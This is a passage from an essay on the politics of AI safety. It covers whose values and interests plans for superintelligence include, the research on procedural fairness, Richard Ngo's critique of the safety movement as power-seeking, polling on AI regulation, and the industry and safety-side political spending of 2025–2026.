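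Alexander is joking about the moon but serious about the shoreline, and he gives little reason to think the point is so narrow. Abundance reaches people only if its owners share it or someone makes them. A pledge is also a poor substitute for a wage, because a worker can withhold her labour from an employer who treats her badly, while someone who lives on a gift has nothing to withhold. Whoever provided the gift could halve it for people whose politics they disliked. Sun quotes Amodei himself making a similar point, that the balance of power in a democracy depends on "the average person having leverage through creating economic value".

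*On Owning Galaxies* challenges an assumption behind the whole discussion, that property rights would survive a superintelligence, and calls it unimaginative. If the paper is right, owning shares in OpenAI would not make the investor any safer than the bus driver.

Some companies have proposed ways to share the gains. In an April 2026 paper, OpenAI suggested higher taxes on capital and a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies. Sun found the paper vague about how any of this would happen, and pointed out that in 2025 the company had removed a cap that limited its investors' returns to 100 times their investment. Anthropic had not yet published a set of economic policies when she wrote. A fund that paid only American citizens would also give nothing to a call-centre worker in Manila whose job goes to an American company's AI.

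### Would any good outcome do?

Some AI safety researchers consider the question of who has a place in the future a distraction. Tamsin Leake, who heads research at Orthogonal, a group working on the theory of AI agents, argued in a LessWrong post that humanity faces two likely outcomes. If someone builds a superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it, everyone dies. If someone builds an aligned one first, everyone gets utopia. The details would depend on who built it, but she thought people would be very happy with any of the versions then available. She concluded that the people racing ahead were mistaken about their own interests, and that the task was to explain this to them rather than treat them as enemies to defeat.

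A commenter agreed with her about extinction and wished he could believe the rest. He wrote that an aligned AI does what its designers want, which may not be good for anyone else. He argued that through most of history, and for most companies and governments today, one party's utopia would mean death or misery for most other people. He wanted a worldwide ban, not a race won by the right people. In the meantime, he favored slower improvements to human intelligence, so that people could settle their differences gradually.

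Tetraspace takes a similar view of the builders in *Alignment to Evil*, arguing that a superintelligence could steer the world to any narrow target. If the organisation that controls it isn't committed to the common good, that target will be whatever the organisation's members happen to like, and everyone else will be neglected.

The two sides in the LessWrong exchange were partly talking about different people. Leake meant the few laboratories closest to building such a machine, while her critic meant everyone who might control one. Her claim is plausible for a laboratory whose staff want all people to live long and freely. But it depends on those staff still being in charge when the machine is built, and on their understanding what a Nigerian Pentecostal or a Bolivian farmer would regard as a good life. Surveys of the field give little reason for confidence on either point.

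Leake has also written, with some hesitation, that telling the public how powerful AI is may do more harm than good because it would prompt more people to build it. If the public weren't told, that knowledge would be more likely to stay with people who had thought hard about the danger. Withholding it might be prudent if she is right about who would build AI, but it would also mean deciding everyone's future while deliberately not telling them.

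### Whose values

In 2022, three years before he took the matter to the conservatives, Miller raised it with effective altruists in an essay called *AI alignment with humans... but with which humans?* He argued that researchers wrote of aligning AI with "human values" as if there were one set of them, when billions of people hold values that conflict. An AI that served a devout Muslim's deepest values might act very differently on blasphemy, marriage or death from one that served an atheist's.

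Some of Yudkowsky's allies find Miller's question maddening. They argue that if the machine will kill whoever builds it, there is no point in fighting over whose values it should have. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to win the race to build it, but Miller's question will matter again as soon as somebody learns to control the machine.

Yudkowsky had in fact offered an answer in 2004. He called it coherent extrapolated volition, and it would have an AI work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The procedure has roughly three steps:

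1. The AI models how each person's wishes would develop with more knowledge, more time to think and more contact with other people.
2. It looks for wishes on which the improved versions of people agree.
3. It acts where they agree strongly, and leaves the rest alone.

Everyone would count, and in the usual version they would count equally. Yudkowsky wanted to give the programmers no special weight, partly so that nobody would have a motive to fight over the machine's instructions. A group that distrusts equal weights could still get a different rule if the improved versions of everyone agreed to adopt one.

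Coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, is the most inclusive proposal from the AI safety field and one of the least practical. Nobody knows how to do the first step, working out those improved wishes, and the wishes might not agree about much. Defenders of the proposal call it an informal sketch of what anyone should want, and Yudkowsky later advised against using it as a goal for the first powerful AI.

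The proposal also consults an idealised version of each person, and someone has to decide what counts as an improvement. A believer may fear that a version of her who "knew more" by a programmer's standards would no longer believe. If the AI told her that this idealised version had given up God, she would have no way to contradict it. In Pitkin's terms, the AI would claim to act in her interests without her authorisation, and she could not dismiss it.

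### Acting for everyone in an emergency

In his 2022 essay *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepted that a few people should not decide how the future goes. He would have preferred a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of superintelligence, but he saw no sign of one. He argued that if a small team could prevent a catastrophe, it should do so, then hand the larger choices back to humanity and leave as little trace of its own preferences as it could.

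The position resembles the ordinary view of emergencies. A passer-by who sees smoke may break down a stranger's door without permission, but he may not then make other changes to the house. It is doubtful, though, whether people who take emergency power will give it back. Romans in a crisis appointed a dictator for a particular task and at most six months, and the system worked for centuries because the senate and the army were strong enough to hold him to that limit. Once they had weakened, Julius Caesar took the office for life. A team with the only superintelligence in the world would face no such check, however sincere its members were at the start.

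Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, worries more broadly about centralised control. In a 2025 essay, *In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI*, she observed that many popular AI safety proposals would restrict the technology to a few approved actors and have an authority watch everyone else. She takes the dangers seriously, but she shares the writer Virginia Postrel's view that open societies improve through many people's trial and error, and she fears that such controls would end that process. People outside the approved group would lose their say and the chance to show that the group was wrong.

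Soares's argument is strongest if the emergency is real, short and obvious. Toner's applies in all other situations, including the years beforehand when someone is building up the power to act. Soares and Yudkowsky have since supported an international ban, which needs governments to agree. A ban gives many more people a say than a secret intervention would, though it creates the enforcement powers that worry Toner.

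### A future that many views could accept

William MacAskill tries to avoid choosing a particular future for society. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a condition from which society can steer itself towards something good, whatever that turns out to be. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he distinguished this approach from utopianism, which aims at a particular ideal society, and from "protopianism", which fixes obvious problems one at a time and may overlook a threat to everyone's existence.

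His model is the convention that drafted the American constitution, which set up a process for making and revising decisions and left most of the decisions to others. The convention's 55 delegates were all white men. They counted an enslaved person as three-fifths of a person when allotting seats in Congress, and gave enslaved people no vote. Later generations amended the document, but ending slavery took a civil war. The comparison shows that a process can be open to revision and still exclude most people at the start, and that those people may suffer greatly before they are included.

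MacAskill prefers a general AI project run by several democracies to one run by the United States alone, mainly because any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, while a whole coalition is unlikely to. If each of four members independently had a one in five chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance of all four doing so would be one in 625. Real democracies tend to fail together, as in Europe in the 1930s, so the true risk is greater. A coalition of democracies would still make decisions for several billion people who don't live in a democracy.

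A second way to reach an acceptable future is to bargain. *Better Futures*, an essay series by MacAskill and colleagues at Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, argues that utopia is unlikely to come easily, partly because a future's value may depend on several factors multiplied together. If five factors each reach 80 percent of the ideal, the future achieves only 33 percent of the ideal value. A future that seems wonderful by common-sense standards may therefore miss most of what was possible, for example because its inhabitants mistreat digital minds without noticing. This undercuts Leake's hope that the details would hardly matter.

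The essays also doubt that everyone will come to agree on what is good. They argue that trade could make up for some of the disagreement. Suppose one group cares mostly about keeping the Earth natural and another mostly about filling distant galaxies with happy minds, as in this invented example:

| | Value of the Earth | Value of space | Result if each gets half of both | Result after a trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
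| Conservationists | 90 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Expansionists | 10 | 90 | 50 | 90 |

Each side gives up what it cares about less, and both do far better than under an even split. Hawley's voters and Bostrom's readers could conceivably make a similar bargain, with unaltered humans living on Earth and posthumans living elsewhere.

*Better Futures* discusses two obstacles to this: threats, and blockers to trade. Someone who can create what others abhor, such as vast numbers of suffering minds, can demand concessions in return for not doing it. If even a few such threats are carried out, the harm might outweigh the benefits of a good deal of successful trade. The most common blocker is concentrated power, because a ruler who already controls everything has no need to bargain.

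Bargaining also requires that people have something to offer. The conservationists in the table did well because they started with half of everything. If they had owned nothing, the expansionists could have taken the Earth as well. A share of the gains and a say in the choice are therefore harder to separate than they first seem, because a permanent underclass would have nothing to bargain with. A compromise could include such people only if someone guaranteed them a stake before the bargaining began.

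### People who want AI to succeed humanity

Some people would be content for humans to have no place in the future. In the book *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark describes an argument in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, defended digital life as the next step in cosmic evolution and accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist" for favouring humans. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, urged people in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, to prepare for machines to succeed them instead of resisting it. Qureshi, who interviewed Sun, reports that she has met a few such people in the industry. Most of the builders she meets have other motives, such as optimism or fear of missing out on wealth, so people who hold this view seem to be a small minority, though some are influential.

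People who would accept AI replacing humanity are a hard case for anyone who says that a plan for AI must include everyone. They are human, and a decision about superintelligence affects them as much as anyone else. Their reasons aren't always callous. If a machine could feel and think more deeply than a person, a preference for humans might look to later generations like white people's preference for other white people.

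In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls considered people in a free society who would deny freedom to others if they could. He held that they keep their rights as citizens, but that the society's terms needn't satisfy them, because they don't offer fair terms to anyone else. On this reasoning, someone who hopes for machine successors to humanity should be free to argue and vote for them. Coherent extrapolated volition would count him too, as one person among billions. But he isn't entitled to a plan that gives him what he wants, since that plan would end everyone else's future without their agreement.

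The same reasoning supports including people whom conservatives would like to exclude. A transhumanist who wants to alter only himself can live alongside neighbours who refuse enhancement, so a permanent ban would exclude him to protect people he had not yet harmed. Hawley would answer that the enhanced will end up ruling everyone else. That risk is a reason to regulate what they can do with their advantages.

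The paths may not stay separate, though. If enhancement gave children a large advantage, most parents might choose it as freely as the couples who chose hearing children. This might continue generation after generation until nobody was left who resembled the people alive now.

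## How being left out could lead to opposition

A group left out of a plan for AI won't necessarily oppose it. Its members may never hear of the plan, or may like it for reasons unrelated to whether it includes them. The complaints about AI safety advocates suggest at least four ways that being left out could lead to opposition.

Suppose Kenya's government, on the advice of foreign safety researchers, proposes requiring a licence to train a very powerful AI model, and an association of software developers in Nairobi opposes the plan. The developers may be acting out of self-interest, because the licence would cost them money and bring them nothing. They may resent the procedure as unfair, because the government held no hearing before it decided. They may suspect that the researchers want the power to decide who gets a licence. Or they may be acting out of group identity, opposing the plan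 because people they regard as opponents support it.

The association could issue the same angry press release in all four cases. An observer could tell the cases apart only if someone changed just one thing about the proposal.

| Mechanism | The complaint | What should reduce the opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The plan offers us nothing | A cheaper licence, even without a hearing |
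| Unfair procedure | Nobody asked us | A hearing before the decision, even if the licence stays the same |
| Suspicion of power | They want control | A licensing office that the advocates do not run and that courts can overrule |
| Group identity | This is the other side's cause | Support from someone the developers trust, with no change to the plan |

Groups usually have more than one of these motives, and some of the motives also apply to groups that haven't been left out. For example, a company that meets ministers every week can oppose a rule because it would cost too much.

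### What a safety measure is worth to a group

The argument from self-interest looks like the simplest of the four, but it is only partly right, as some invented numbers show. The argument is that people who expect nothing from AI have less to protect, so they should be less willing to make sacrifices for its safety.

Suppose a measure cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 5 percent. Two groups each value their survival at 100. The excluded group expects no share of AI's benefits, while the included group expects a share it values at another 100. The included group would lose both its survival and its benefits in a catastrophe, so the cut in risk is worth 10 to it and 5 to the excluded group.

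| | Excluded group | Included group |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the cut in risk | 5 | 10 |
| Cost if the measure has a direct cost of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Position | Opposes | Supports |
| Cost if the measure has a direct cost of 3 and a delay that loses 8% of the benefits | 3 | 11 |
| Position | Supports | Opposes |

When the measure has only a direct cost, exclusion leads to opposition. When it also delays AI, the excluded group loses nothing by waiting and supports it, while the included group opposes it. (The 11 assumes that the included group is sure to survive to enjoy its benefits. With a 95 percent chance of survival, the cost would be 10.6, and the group would still oppose.)

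The general rule is short. Let *r* be the cut in risk, *S* the value of survival, *B* the group's share of the benefits, *c* the direct cost and *d* the fraction of the benefits that the delay loses. A group supports the measure when

*r* × (*S* + *B*) > *c* + *d* × *B*

Each extra unit of *B* adds *r* to the left side and *d* to the right. A bigger share of the benefits therefore makes a group more likely to support the measure only if *r* exceeds *d*. An outside audit that takes a week probably meets that condition, but a ten-year moratorium may not.

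Some groups expect AI to make them worse off. If translators put their share at −50, the cut in risk is worth 2.5 to them and the delay spares them another 4. After the direct cost of 3, they come out 3.5 ahead. They are then the strongest supporters of the delay, although they have the least interest in preventing the catastrophe. If a public wealth fund then gave them a full share of 100, they would turn against the delay, so sharing the gains of AI more fairly could lose the advocates an ally.

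People do not make these calculations, and political scientists have long found that voters' opinions on policy follow their own finances only loosely. But the calculations do show that knowing a group was left out is not enough to tell which side its interests favour, because that also depends on whether the measure takes money, time or both.

### Whether being asked makes people accept a decision

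Researchers have tested the procedural mechanism much more, mostly outside AI. According to procedural fairness theory, people will accept a decision they dislike if they think the authority reached it fairly. Researchers in this tradition have focused most on "voice", the chance to state an opinion before the decision.

Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, tested the theory in 28 experiments in Sweden. In most, people read about an imaginary local decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. In nine, the researchers gave school classes about $290 each, on average, to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. The researchers randomly varied how the decision was made, then asked participants how fair the process had been and how willing they were to accept the result.

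The table gives five of the comparisons, with acceptance on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers expected people to prefer the procedure in bold.

| Comparison | People | Effect of procedure | Effect of getting one's preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts decide: **class discusses it first** or not | 118 students | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Class votes: **class discusses it first** or not | 96 students | 0.01 | 0.36 |
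| Class votes: **neutral organisers** or biased ones | 210 students | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Religious symbols: **referendum** or experts | 312 adults | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Ban on begging: **referendum** or local council | 1,001 adults | 0.02 | 0.42 |

Getting the preferred outcome mattered more than the procedure in all 28 experiments. Every effect of the outcome was statistically significant, but the only significant effects of procedure were those of neutral organisers and of the referendum on religious symbols.

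Letting students discuss the choice before the experts decided about the class money improved their opinion of the process but barely changed their opinion of the decision. Students who could discuss it first rated the process 0.17 points fairer, but each additional point of perceived fairness went with only 0.27 points more acceptance. Multiplying the two gives an increase in acceptance of less than 0.05 points.

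In 25 of the 27 main experiments, people who got what they wanted also rated the procedure as fairer than people who did not. So when a group complains that it wasn't consulted, it may partly be objecting to the result. That objection need not be selfish. Esaiasson and colleagues point out that someone who opposes a road charge because it falls hardest on poor drivers still counts as a loser if it passes.

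Results are much more encouraging in studies that measure only how fair people think a policy is. Researchers pooled 89 datasets on climate taxes and laws, covering 119,465 people in 33 countries, and compared fifteen possible influences on public support. Perceived fairness and effectiveness mattered most, while demographic differences hardly mattered. Other researchers surveyed the same people more than once in a large land-use dispute and found that those who judged the procedure fair were more willing to trust the authority and accept the outcome.

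These are correlations, and the Swedish experiments show why that matters. Someone who already likes a carbon tax may call it fair for that reason. They may also mean that the right people pay it, whether or not the government consulted them. The land-use survey is closer to a real dispute over AI because its respondents had something at stake for a long time, but it didn't randomly assign them to fair or unfair procedures.

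Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether procedure matters more when the stakes are high. In the German experiment in *Do direct-democratic procedures lead to higher acceptance than political representation?* (2016), voters were more willing to accept a decision on an important issue if it came from a direct vote rather than from a party or an expert committee, especially if they disagreed with the result. The procedure made no difference on issues of little importance. But Earle and Siegrist found, in Swiss and American experiments described by Esaiasson and colleagues, that procedure stopped mattering when people considered the issue important.

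The two results may differ because the German voters could get a vote, which gives the losing side a share in the decision, while Earle and Siegrist tested only whether experts let the public comment. If so, the results would support demands for real power over AI more than they support consultations. But the Swedish experiment on begging, a heated national issue at the time, also offered a vote, and the vote had almost no effect. The two survey experiments in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* likewise found that people whose side won considered the decision much more acceptable.

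It is uncertain how far any of this applies to AI. The tests of voice covered only 118 and 96 students, so they could have missed a moderate effect. In the first, the true effect on acceptance could plausibly be as large as 0.10. Only a class party was at stake, whereas AI could affect people's jobs or lives. The experiments also tested a single decision by an authority that most Swedes had some reason to trust. AI safety advocates are self-appointed, and a group may want them to listen as a sign that they deserve any trust. Esaiasson and colleagues accept that fair procedures may build trust over many years, which their experiments could not detect.

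The biased organisers intervened for the side that had lost the vote and made the class vote again. Of the twelve experiments that varied how one kind of body reached its decision, this was the only one in which the procedure significantly changed acceptance. If the same is true of AI, a government that consults the public and then overrides the answer may provoke more anger than one that never consults it. This is a reason to avoid participation-washing, which means consulting people for show without letting the result change the decision. But Esaiasson and colleagues quote an earlier scholar's warning that people's liking for fair procedures leaves them open to manipulation, so a sham consultation might still win acceptance if nobody detects it.

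Even if having a say did not make people more likely to accept a decision, they might still be entitled to it. The all-affected principle bases that entitlement on their interests in the decision.

### Suspicion of power

A group can also object to AI safety advocates because of what they might become. Richard Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, made this argument from inside the field while he worked at OpenAI. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. His examples were:

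- raising a lot of money
- gaining influence in governments and companies
- trying to control how developers shape the values of AI systems
- favouring people who worry about AI for jobs and grants
- keeping research and the weights of models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from the public
- recruiting students at high schools and universities

Any movement has to do some of this. Ngo thought AI safety did more of it than most, because its members judge actions by their consequences, feel that time is short, and work mainly through elites who think alike.

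Ngo also claimed that the rest of the world defends itself against such behaviour. Outsiders cannot see motives, and people who want power for selfish reasons also give noble ones, so it is sensible to ignore the stated reasons and look at who ends up with more power. He explained several reactions this way, including criticism of billionaire donors, conspiratorial press stories, the ethics researchers' question about whose values AI would have, and the growth of an accelerationist movement around open-source AI. He expected the struggles to get worse as more people realised that control over AI was worth fighting for.

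Ngo added that the problem can escalate when someone believes it is his job to ensure that AI goes well. He sees other people as threats to his plan and tries to control them. They resist, which alarms him, so he tries to gain still more control. Ngo advised advocates to inform the public, to build safeguards against concentrated power, and to care more about whether decision-makers were competent than whether they already shared the advocates' fears.

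Unlike the other three, this mechanism explains why a well-argued policy from sincere people can make opponents more hostile. It would also explain why people who have plenty of influence themselves, such as Palantir's Shyam Sankar, describe the advocates as plotting to take control. But the post drew strong objections.

Several readers pointed out that Ngo worked at OpenAI, which was trying to build what might become the most powerful technology in history. One reader observed that much of the behaviour on Ngo's list amounted to people trying to stop it. Ngo added a disclaimer about his job and replied in the post that companies do seek power, and that this is a big reason the public distrusts them. His reply answers the charge of hypocrisy better than it defends his theory. If resistance grows with the power somebody seeks, the AI companies should have met far more of it than a few non-profits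 did, yet they went on raising money and training larger models.

Others doubted that the advocates were unusual. A reader asked whether anyone had compared them with the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, or the Fabian Society, which helped to found Britain's Labour Party. Ngo answered that he had compared them only with most advocacy groups, and had given reasons. Neither he nor his critics had measurements. Another reader mentioned the Gates Foundation, which is rich, works with dozens of governments and sometimes lobbies them. The foundation has remained successful, though the conspiracy theories about Bill Gates suggest that he has also attracted suspicion.

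Self-interest is a simpler explanation for some of the backlash, and it requires no suspicion of anyone's motives. A reader argued that environmentalists were bound to meet resistance because they wanted polluters to pay for pollution and nobody likes a new cost. Accelerationists, too, would have clashed with any movement that wanted to slow AI down. Ngo replied that it is much easier to organise against an enemy. He had seen flags that adapted the libertarian slogan "come and take it" to AI chips, and he knew libertarians whom California's AI safety bill of 2024 had pushed towards the accelerationists. These are anecdotes, but Ngo is right to distinguish disagreement from organised opposition, since a disagreement can exist for years before it becomes a movement.

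In the discussion, one reader joked about a future post warning advocates of the world's defences against people who try to look legitimate. The joke exposed the theory's weakest point, which is that a backlash is no evidence that the advocates have grasped for power if every strategy provokes one.

The discussion also distinguished people who ask the American government to regulate AI from people who would build a powerful AI to stop everyone else from building one. Only the second group would be in charge afterwards. Ngo thought most proposed rules would still give safety advocates a good deal of power, because they would end up judging which models developers could release. Whether he is right depends on who works at the regulatory agency. In the Kenyan example, the government could test his explanation by keeping the foreign researchers off the licensing board, but it would then have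 to find the expertise elsewhere.

### Two fears about control

Ngo developed the argument in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), the transcript of a talk. He said that the fear of concentrated power is itself a fear about AI. Some people worry that AI will let a small group of terrorists build a biological weapon, so they want central control. Others worry that a few officials, companies or machines will control AI and use it to rule everyone else, so they want openness. Each group therefore sees the other's remedy as dangerous. Ngo associated central control with Democrats and East Coast elites, and openness with Republicans and the West Coast.

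If that is correct, some opponents of safety measures fear a different catastrophe, and a promise to consult them will not help if the plan itself puts more power in fewer hands. Ngo recommended checks and balances like those in the American constitution, and thought an agency with a simple power to veto models would not satisfy both sides.

In the comments, a reader objected to the party labels because many people on the American left also fear concentrated power, citing their campaigns to break up large technology companies and their dislike of Palantir's security work. Ngo also warned in the talk that AI safety could do as much unintended harm as environmentalism, which he blamed for blocking nuclear power. Another reader agreed that environmentalism had done more harm than people realise and that other causes should expect similar side effects. His only objection was that Ngo's description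 of environmentalism was too extreme to take seriously, since environmentalists had also greatly reduced air and water pollution.

In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo now criticised the community for a different reason, arguing that alignment researchers had been too timid towards the powerful. For years they had given Sam Altman, and to a lesser extent Dario Amodei, the benefit of the doubt, and some had helped to build the forerunners of ChatGPT in the name of safety. He was dismayed to find that he had once downvoted a forum post about this, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. He concluded that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their aims cannot be trusted with great power, and neither can communities that fail to hold them to account.

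This gives outsiders a more solid reason for suspicion than the 2024 post did. They don't have to guess at the advocates' motives if they can look at the record, which shows that people who warned about AI went on to help found and staff the companies that built it. One person who replied to Ngo drew the opposite lesson, arguing that the field had failed through political naivety and should now work with money and power, leaving better norms to its intellectual wing. A movement that took this advice might win more laws, but it would also fit Ngo's original description more closely.

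### When an issue belongs to the other side

A later review of the 2024 post on LessWrong gave it a score of zero. The reviewer did not dispute Ngo's facts but thought he had greatly underestimated how hard it would be to keep AI safety out of party politics. The reviewer argued that Americans have sorted themselves into parties along social lines, and that their voting system rewards division. Once voters pay attention to an issue, the parties will take opposite sides on it, however modestly its advocates behave. Advocates need that attention to get laws passed, so on this account they can't avoid polarisation by being more cooperative.

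Climate change is the usual precedent. Hornsey, Harris and colleagues pooled 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 countries in *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change* (2016). Values, ideology and political orientation predicted belief in climate change much better than education, sex or experience of extreme weather did. This fits the identity mechanism, but it is a correlation, and it concerns belief in a problem rather than support for a remedy. A person who distrusts government may doubt climate change because she dislikes the proposed remedies, without copying anyone else's view.

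Experiments can separate the effect of a policy's content from the effect of who supports it. In studies that the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, American students judged welfare policies. When Cohen told them which party supported a policy, they followed their own party whether the policy was generous or harsh, and they denied that the party's position had influenced them. But the parties had held well-known positions on welfare for decades. AI still has no clear party line, and both the populist Steve Bannon and the socialist Bernie Sanders demand restrictions.

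Attention also does not always divide the parties. In July 2024, after years of publicity about children and social media, the Senate passed a child safety bill by 91 votes to 3, though it did not become law that year. If the reviewer is right, opposition to AI safety will grow with publicity and follow party lines, even if advocates bring every group into their discussions. If Ngo is right, opposition will arise in response to visible attempts at control, appear in both parties, and ease when advocates give some control away.

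Leaving a group out can still affect which side it ends up on. People judge whose cause an issue is partly by who talks about it. Only four of 125 surveyed researchers in the field were conservatives, so few could present AI safety to other conservatives as a cause they share. If identity is the main obstacle, one trusted conservative who takes up the cause should win over more conservatives than a public hearing or a cheaper licence would.

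## Who supports and who opposes AI safety measures

If being left out turns people against AI safety measures, the groups least represented in the field should oppose those measures most. Few alignment researchers and effective altruists are women or religious, and even fewer are conservative. So women should support safety rules less than men do, Republicans less than Democrats, and older people less than younger people.

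Voters are an imperfect test of the prediction that leaving groups out creates opposition, because most of them know nothing about who works in AI safety and can hardly resent it. The prediction also has to hold among the people who organise and pay for opposition, most of whom are American, because lobbyists, commentators and senators do know who works in the field.

### What voters want

Someone who worries about AI may not want to slow it down, or may want to but not trust the people who campaign for that. Pollsters ask about worry most often. The table draws on American surveys by Gallup, the Pew Research Center, YouGov and NBC News, and a British one by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The newest figures are from David Shor of the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research, as quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. The questions are shortened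 in the table.

| Poll | People asked | Question | Answer | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 US adults | How will AI affect the United States over 20 years? | 17% positively | Men 22%, women 12% |
| Ada Lovelace and Turing, late 2024 | 3,513 UK residents | Would laws make you more comfortable with AI? | 72% yes | Worried about police facial recognition: 39% of everyone, 57% of black people, 52% of Asian people |
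| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep AI safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or go as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules | Democrats 88%, Republicans 79% |
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | Does more AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited | More concerned: Republicans 50%, Democrats 51% |
| YouGov, 2025 | US voters | Should Congress stop states from regulating AI? | Over 55% objected | Aged 18–34: 70% objected |
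| NBC News, March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | 57% yes, 34% no | – |
| Shor, September 2026 | US voters | How likely is AI to threaten humanity's survival? | 64% very or somewhat likely | Majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action |

Women contradict the prediction that groups left out of AI safety will oppose it. Far fewer women than men work in the field, yet women expect less good from AI, and Gallup found that majorities in every main group it examined wanted to keep the rules. Republicans fit the prediction slightly. They were nine points less likely than Democrats to want to keep the rules, but four in five still did. Young voters fit it too, though many of them fear that AI will take their first jobs, which is reason enough to want states to regulate it.

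The British survey has the most detail on race and income. Black and Asian people were more worried than others about police use of facial recognition, and people on low incomes saw less benefit in AI than richer people did. These findings concern present uses of AI, so they don't show what the same people think of a moratorium. They do suggest that people with little influence over AI are suspicious of the technology itself, which gives them a reason to want rules.

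Support for slowing AI depends more on the wording. Gallup offered a choice between rules and speed, and "rules" is the easier answer to give. The Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in autumn 2025, and 64 percent said that nobody should build it until it is proven safe, or ever, which is the position the institute campaigns for. In September 2026 the betting site Polymarket posted, without naming the pollster, that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. Mowshowitz, who supports the advocates, doubted that the full shift in opinion would remain after correcting for how much attention AI was getting that month. Shor's finding is harder to dismiss, because majorities in both parties still wanted government action after his firm had reminded them of the risk from China.

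Hardly anyone has measured trust in safety advocates. Pew asked in 2025 whether people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats said they did. The gap probably reflects what each side thinks of President Trump. Pollsters could ask voters whether they would accept the same safety test from a government laboratory, a university and a non-profit funded by effective altruists. Until they do, it remains possible that many conservatives want the rules but dislike the people proposing them.

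The pattern between countries is different. Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, and in the median country 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, while 16 percent were more excited than concerned. Americans, whose country has the most AI safety researchers, were among the most worried at 50 percent, and South Koreans were among the least at 16 percent. So people far from the field seem to worry less, but this may be because they expect more from the technology, and it doesn't mean they oppose rules for it.

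Voters also consider many other issues more important than AI. According to Shor, AI rose as much in importance to voters in one week of September 2026 as in the whole year before, reaching 22nd place out of 39 issues, about level with crime. Politicians can ignore what a majority wants on an issue ranked that low, at least for a while, which gives organised groups considerable room to influence policy.

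### Money against regulation, and money for it

The largest of those groups is Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Texas Public Radio reported that Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded it to support candidates who favour AI and campaign against those who want regulation. The newsletter article *The Influence Machine* puts its contributions and commitments at more than $140 million, and names Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the investor Ron Conway among its other donors. David Sacks endorsed a second group, Innovation Council Action, which planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the 2026 midterm elections, according to *AI populism's safety problem* in Transformer.

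Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member running for Congress in a crowded Democratic primary. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, which sets safety requirements for large AI developers. According to Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Bores was far behind until the committee attacked him, and the attack boosted his campaign. Spending against a candidate can draw attention to his position on AI, which may not hurt him when most voters share it.

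Other spending is less visible. Build American AI, a sister organisation of the super PAC, hired a marketing agency that offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a single TikTok video. The journalist Taylor Lorenz, whose account Obsolete quotes, learned of this when the agency approached her. The videos were meant to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans, and did not have to claim that AI was safe. Money and partisanship can therefore work together to create opposition. A donor with a financial motive can pay for a patriotic argument, which a viewer with no stake in any AI company may then believe.

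A later investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, also found that over 80 influencers on X had probably been paid for posts that defended chip sales to China or attacked "AI doomers". One post was marked as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns were connected to Innovation Council Action. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* dropped the "probably" and stated that the groups had paid, but it also noted that nothing conclusively tied Nvidia to the campaigns and that OpenAI had distanced itself from Leading the Future.

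The safety side has money too. Gizmodo reported that former congressman Brad Carson set out to build a rival political group and spoke to wealthy donors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic gave that effort, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and has since announced its own employee-funded political committee. A campaign called Irreplaceable has offered organisers $2,000 a week to prepare student walkouts at more than 100 colleges. It names no donors, and one of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, a hostile account.

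On these figures, the two industry-aligned groups had raised, received pledges for or planned to spend over $240 million, about twelve times Anthropic's gift. The comparison leaves out any undisclosed donations on either side and the philanthropic grants that have supported safety research for years. It also doesn't show what anyone believes. Andreessen was already writing in 2023 that fears of extinction were overblown, two years before the super PAC existed.

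Some companies have also used the courts. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify, to several AI safety non-profits, including Encode. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that October that OpenAI was suspicious because so many organisations had opposed its restructuring after Elon Musk sued to stop it. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case. The TechCrunch article *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reported this alongside Sacks's accusation the same week that Anthropic was positioning itself as a foe of the Trump administration. A company that wants to change its legal structure has a financial reason to put pressure on groups that oppose the change, whoever their members are.

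### The backlash of September 2026

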